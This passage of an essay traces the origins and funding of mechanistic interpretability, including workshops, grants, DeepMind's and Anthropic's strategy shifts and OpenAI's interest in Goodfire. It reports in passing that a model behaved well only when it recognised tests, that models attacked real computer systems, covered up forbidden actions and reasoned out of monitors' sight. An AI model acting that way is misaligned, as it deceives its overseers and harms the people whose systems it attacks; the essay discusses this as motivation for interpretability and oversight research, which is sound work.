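Rediscovery supports premise 1 in one sense. Academics had published work on patching, probes and sparse autoencoders before the forum community used them, so those ideas could arise without effective altruism. The publication dates the critics cite are good evidence for this.

But the critics also say that the newcomers hadn't read the earlier work. If so, any method the newcomers reinvented has a second origin, independent of academia, in a community with close ties to effective altruism.

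How much this matters depends on the method. Activation patching probably reached Nanda from academics, through ROME. Anthropic's sparse autoencoders built on earlier academic work, which the researchers cited. The modular addition study cites no academic work on probes and none of the 2020 patching papers, but Nanda acknowledges that it draws heavily on Anthropic's papers on transformers and induction heads. He writes that the investigation would never have happened without mentoring from Olah and the rest of Anthropic's team. That line of research goes back to the Circuits thread and to image research at Google. Causal scrubbing and the logit lens are more likely to have developed mainly on the forums.

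Most of the important methods came from outside effective altruism, but not always from the academics who published them first. Not everyone on the forums was an effective altruist, either. Nanda, who is an effective altruist, was pleased in 2024 that people who didn't seem to identify with the movement were using the term "mechanistic interpretability", and that the field was growing "outside of the EA bubble". He was also acknowledging that much of the field had been inside it.

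### Joint workshops and a shared label

Belinkov responded to the split by asking the newcomers on social media to submit their work to ACL venues, and in December 2023 the academic workshop held a panel on mechanistic interpretability in Singapore. BlackboxNLP (2023) had 66 submissions that year, so the workshop was not struggling. Nanda conceded that the newcomers' growing interest in academic conferences had not extended to specialised language venues like this one. One obstacle had been the ACL's restrictions on circulating papers before review, which it has since lifted.

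Both communities helped organise the next meeting, ICML's *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, in July 2024. The organisers included Nanda, Lawrence Chan, the language researcher Mor Geva and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark. In his announcement, *Mechanistic interpretability workshop happening at ICML 2024*, Nanda also thanked Atticus Geiger as an organiser and listed Olah and David Bau among the speakers. The workshop combined practices from both communities. According to the ICML Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop website, reviewers did not know who had written a paper, as is usual in academia. The organisers also welcomed negative results and clear explanations of other people's work, which are more typical of a forum.

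The workshop returned to ICML in Seoul in July 2026. *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* invited work at any stage, from unpublished drafts to papers already accepted by the main conference. Meanwhile, a regional series had started in New England. At its 2024 meeting (NEMI, 2024), Tegmark gave the welcome, Martin Wattenberg of Harvard gave the opening keynote, and Krueger joined a panel on how mechanistic interpretability could help keep AI safe.

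Academics also adopted the name. In 2025, computer vision researchers held a workshop called *Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision* at CVPR, their main conference, although Olah had coined the term to distance his work from the saliency maps then popular in their field. Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute language researchers' adoption of the name partly to practical pressures: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients." Academics who adopt the name may be doing much the same research as before, so its spread is weak evidence that the two groups have merged.

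Academic language researchers are still more likely to use linguistics and the theory of abstract computing machines, while the newer community prefers circuits and the study of how networks change during training. It also still tends to choose general machine learning conferences, or its own workshops, over ACL conferences and workshops.

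## Who pays for the work now and whether it still depends on effective altruism

Saphra and Wiegreffe wrote at the end of their 2024 history that the alignment community might one day turn away from mechanistic interpretability, whose value some of its members had been questioning since 2023. If that happened, they wrote, many researchers might leave and "some generous resources could disappear", but others would probably continue out of curiosity or because they believed that people should understand the tools they use.

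Their scenario suggests testing premise 4 by asking how much of the work would stop if the effective altruism movement withdrew its money and interest. Money and interest need separate tests because work can depend on one without the other. Google could keep paying an interpretability team even if everyone on it decided that other research would do more to reduce AI risk. A professor with no interest in AI risk may still need an Open Philanthropy grant to employ a postdoc.

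The financial loss depends on the share of a group's budget that comes from the movement, s, and the fraction of that money other funders would replace, r. The group loses

s × (1 − r)

of its budget. A hypothetical non-profit that gets 80 per cent of its income from effective altruist funders, and could replace a quarter of it, loses 60 per cent. A university laboratory that gets 20 per cent from them, and could replace half, loses 10 per cent. Grant records give a rough idea of s. Nobody can look up r, but the size and terms of other grants are some guide to it.

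### Public money for a shared laboratory

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) granted Northeastern University $9 million for the National Deep Inference Fabric, a platform that lets researchers run large language models and examine their internal computations. Academics previously had no such facility. David Bau, who led *Network Dissection*, heads the project, according to Northeastern University's *NSF funds groundbreaking research project led by Northeastern to ‘democratize’ artificial intelligence* (2024).

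The NSF commits the money in stages. HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Large AI Systems*, an entry in a database of government awards, shows that the commitment had grown from $1,609,400 to $6,191,643 by October 2025. The NSF had yet to commit about $2.8 million of the announced sum.

Open Philanthropy's three known grants for research in Bau's laboratory total about $1.8 million. If these and the NSF grant were its only support, the effective altruist share would be about a sixth. That probably understates how much the laboratory needs Open Philanthropy, because the NSF is paying for a platform that other researchers will use too, while Open Philanthropy's money goes to the laboratory's own studies. Losing Open Philanthropy's money might end some of those studies but would not close the platform.

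The NSF is a government agency with no evident ties to effective altruism or Anthropic. The reasons for the project also go beyond concern about AI catastrophe. Northeastern University's *National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) to advance the science of AI* cites both uses in areas such as health care and the growing gap between how well machine learning works and how well scientists can explain it. Bau calls the strength of large networks "one of the greatest mysteries in science today".

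### Schmidt Sciences and Open Philanthropy compared

Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, invited proposals for interpretability research in 2026, with a deadline of 26 May. It offered $300,000 to $1 million per project for one to three years. The maximum grant is the same as in Open Philanthropy's 2021 call, but a project can last a year longer.

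The subject is much narrower than in 2021. Schmidt Sciences wants methods that detect when a language model contradicts what it internally represents as true, and methods that steer it back towards the truth. These must outperform methods that don't use the model's weights. A new way of training sparse autoencoders would be ineligible unless the researchers also tested whether it helped with deception. Schmidt Sciences calls the programme a pilot that might lead to a significantly larger investment if it makes meaningful progress.

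Schmidt Sciences' *AI Interpretability* also describes a planned competition in which teams must find deceptive behaviour without knowing in advance what it is. A separate programme on trustworthy AI, advertised in *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*, offers grants of two sizes, up to $1 million and from $1 million to more than $5 million. Interpretability is only one part of that programme.

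Schmidt's money comes from outside effective altruism but has several links to the movement. Eric Schmidt invested in Anthropic's first funding round. Schmidt Sciences had the EA-funded group Apollo compile its 2025 review of open problems, and Schmidt Sciences is also one of FAR AI's backers. Its call for proposals appeared on the Alignment Forum, and an effective altruism website advertised it as *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)*. The advertisement shows only that Schmidt Sciences and the movement want to reach some of the same researchers. The review is a stronger link because it may have influenced what Schmidt Sciences chose to support.

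The nearest comparison is Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* of early 2025, which covered technical AI safety in general. Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million over five months, with more available if it received enough good applications. The request listed 21 research areas, seven of them under "model transparency". Five of those seven are clearly interpretability, and the other two are mainly about building models that do more of their reasoning in words.

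| Programme | Money | Part for interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, 2021 call | $15.7 million awarded | 5 of 23 listed recipients |
| Open Philanthropy, 2025 call | About $40 million planned | 5 to 7 of 21 areas |
| NSF, National Deep Inference Fabric | $9 million announced | All |
| Schmidt Sciences, 2026 pilot | $300,000 to $1 million per project | All |

If Open Philanthropy had divided the $40 million equally among the areas, interpretability would have received between $9.5 million and $13.3 million. The same method gives $3.4 million for the earlier call. These estimates are crude because the list of areas doesn't show how much each one received, but they suggest that the movement's spending on interpretability was still growing in 2025.

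In 2021 Open Philanthropy published Olah's request for work towards understanding an entire network. By 2025 it had become more selective and favoured interpretability that could be put to use. It marked eight areas as favourites, and the only one under model transparency was practical applications of methods that use a model's internals. It noted that interpretability had rarely outperformed methods that treat the model as a black box, and it wanted researchers to look beyond sparse autoencoders.

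### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

Google pays for its own interpretability team, so the team would lose no funding if effective altruist grants ended. It is harder to judge how much the team depends on the movement's interest. The best evidence is the team's change of strategy in December 2025.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that their team had stopped trying to reverse engineer networks completely. They were disappointed with their own progress and that of others. Sparse autoencoders still lost information, with no sign that the problem would go away. Models could also compensate for a disabled part, as the backup heads in GPT-2 had done, which made causal experiments hard to interpret. New models produced long chains of reasoning, used tools and worked over many steps, so an explanation of how a model chose one word covered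 less and less of what it did.

The team now starts with a problem that matters for making artificial general intelligence safe, and measures progress with tests on existing models, which it calls proxy tasks. In one task, researchers give a model a hidden goal, and colleagues who don't know the goal try to discover it. The team tries the simplest methods first, including asking the model, and develops new ones only if those fail. It also allows exploratory work, but aims to limit it to about two weeks before looking for a task that could confirm the findings.

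Its main example comes from Anthropic's pre-release tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to zero. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it noticed one. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction in the model's activations that represented being tested, then ran the tests again, and the rate rose to about 8 per cent. They had found the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, much as in activation addition, and sparse autoencoders did no better. They understood very little else about what was going on in the model.

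This is a good argument for simple methods, though it is only one case and the subtraction only partly solved the problem. The case is weaker evidence against trying to understand whole networks, because nobody had a complete explanation to compare with the simple method. Nanda and his colleagues accept that the ambitious approach may work with more time and investment. They want it judged by its results on practical tasks, and think most additional researchers would achieve more elsewhere. Nanda was blunter in an interview with 80,000 Hours. The interviewer, Wiblin, reported that Nanda considered the most ambitious vision "probably dead".

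*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on the EA Forum, objects to the new standard. It argues that interpretability takes extra effort but its results have to compete with those of methods that don't, so projects survive by winning on a practical measure, whether or not they produce any understanding. Proxy tasks can partly meet this objection. A researcher who claims to understand why a model deceives someone can predict which small change to the prompt will stop the deception, and then check. But a successful prediction about one prompt falls far short of Olah's aim of explaining every parameter.

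The change of strategy shows how much the team's direction depends on its members' concern about AI. They say their main priority is a good outcome from advanced AI, and they want their work to be useful within about ten years, partly because they think such AI could arrive in two to five years. Nanda considers himself part of the effective altruism community, though the others may not. If they all lost interest in AI risk, Google could still employ them to study its models, but they would probably choose different problems. They say they would keep roughly the same method.

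### Anthropic's new priorities

A year later, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change in Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team had historically aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully by breaking them down into components. Over the previous year, it had moved towards work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards using other levels of description to study what models think.

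One reason was that developers may be losing the ability to monitor a model by reading what it writes. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of an earlier model. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, developers need to inspect the activations. Another reason was that models, including Claude, had misbehaved in practice. Some had attacked real people's computer systems, and some had tried to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic wanted to find the causes and explain them to the public.

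Anthropic no longer needs effective altruist investors, and these reasons would still apply if its researchers lost interest in the movement. A company that sells a model has to know why the model attacked someone's computer. The argument is weaker for the older, more ambitious programme, which had no such immediate use, but some of that work continues. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (August 2026), Turner, Wu and Batson still describe the hope of reading a network like a computer program. They trained a one-layer model and scored each weight by how strongly it affects the output and whether it helps or harms the model's predictions, as a step towards separating the real circuits from the side effects of superposition.

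Saphra and Wiegreffe's prediction has therefore come partly true. Two leading teams with safety motives have turned away from complete reverse engineering, but they still look inside models. Their work is still mechanistic interpretability in the broad technical sense, though most of it no longer meets the strictest standard, which requires the whole causal path from input to output. The DeepMind team agrees that its new programme is too broad to count as mechanistic interpretability, and doesn't think the label matters.

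There is little sign so far that researchers or money are leaving the field. Wiblin said it had grown from "a handful of researchers" to hundreds in five years. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering*, which already lists the DeepMind announcement among its critiques, estimates that 100 to 200 researchers still work full-time on recovering models' internal algorithms. Its examples include Olah and the academics Bau and Belinkov. The ICML workshop met again in July 2026, seven months after the announcement. But most grants last at least a year, and researchers need time to change subject, so it would be too early to see the full effect of the DeepMind decision, let alone Anthropic's.

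### A start-up that OpenAI wanted to buy

Companies now pay for interpretability as a service. In November 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported on talks between OpenAI and Goodfire, a start-up that builds tools for examining models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken to Goodfire several times. OpenAI's staff had spent the summer trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company.

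According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Goodfire turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more useful on its own. It did agree to send interpretability researchers into the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Goodfire as one of four outside assessors, along with Apollo, METR and Transluce. Goodfire's task is to monitor and debug training runs and help with alignment, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work.

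The price OpenAI considered was about 12 times Coefficient Giving's estimated spending on all AI safety in 2025. A purchase price includes hopes of future profit, so it isn't directly comparable to a research budget. Still, a company that a customer considers buying at that price does not need charitable grants to continue.

Goodfire has ties to the older network, because Anthropic is one of its investors. Goodfire also employs Nick Cammarata, formerly of OpenAI's Clarity team. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work, which means OpenAI was trying to buy back expertise it had once paid for.

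### Non-profits and newcomers

Non-profits would suffer most if funders tied to effective altruism withdrew. The three largest AI safety funders in Manifund's estimates for 2025 are all in or close to the movement, so a group that lost one of them could not then count on the others.

Schmidt Sciences could replace only part of the money. Its grants go up to $1 million, less than half of the $2.2 million that Apollo received in a single Open Philanthropy grant for general support, and recipients have to spend the money on a project about deception. A group like Timaeus, which studies the training process, might not qualify without changing its research. FAR AI is in a better position because it already has several kinds of backer.

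Newcomers also depend heavily on the movement. Open Philanthropy awarded MATS $5.7 million across 2024 and 2025, and Good Ventures pays for much of ARENA. Saphra and Wiegreffe call MATS a key point of entry for people from outside machine learning, and name the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative as its supporter. Without such programmes, a software engineer would have far fewer paid ways to try interpretability for three months, because a doctorate takes years and companies usually want experience.

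Anthropic has started to provide another route through the Anthropic Fellows Program, where Kola Ayonrinde led a project to improve the Jacobian lens, a method for reading out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that the original method averages gradients from many positions in a text, weighting them equally. If three positions have gradients of 2 and a noisy one has −6, the average is zero and the signal is lost. The new version groups similar activations, averages each group separately, and learns to ignore the groups that give poor results.

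The project shows that a company can pay for this kind of apprenticeship, but Ayonrinde was already experienced, having co-written the strict philosophical definition of the field in 2025. One company's fellowship would also be a poor substitute for a course like ARENA, whose graduates can work anywhere. If effective altruist money stopped, newcomers would probably still arrive through universities and companies, but in smaller numbers and with more conventional backgrounds.

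### Whether the newer funders copied the agenda

One could accept these figures and still argue that the newer funders are following effective altruists. In the 2021 call for proposals he wrote for Open Philanthropy, Olah justified interpretability partly as a way to catch an AI that deceives its developers. Five years later, Schmidt Sciences made deception the subject of its whole programme, after an EA-funded group had compiled its review of the field. Bau had Open Philanthropy grants before the NSF paid for the new platform, and the grants may have helped his laboratory grow large enough to run it.

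One counterargument is that companies and governments would have wanted to understand language models anyway, because the models became so important commercially. OpenAI's interest in Goodfire fits this view, since it followed security breaches rather than a grant or a forum post. The NSF was also funding interpretability research before the movement was. It supported Zeiler and Fergus's work on image networks in 2013, before Open Philanthropy had taken up AI safety, and later helped fund *Network Dissection*. Schmidt Sciences' definition of deception includes flattery and misplaced confidence, both of which users encounter in ordinary chatbots.

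The reply is probably right about most of the money but less convincing about the choice of topic. Without effective altruism, governments and companies would very likely still fund research on the insides of language models. But they might spend the money mainly on fixing errors and explaining decisions to regulators, and less on studying models with hidden goals.

Even if Schmidt Sciences got its interest in deception entirely from effective altruists, it could still pay for the research after they had moved on, and so could OpenAI. The supply of researchers is a stronger reason to doubt that the work is independent of effective altruism. Schmidt Sciences can only fund people who know how to do the work, and many of those people, particularly at non-profits, have come through programmes like MATS.
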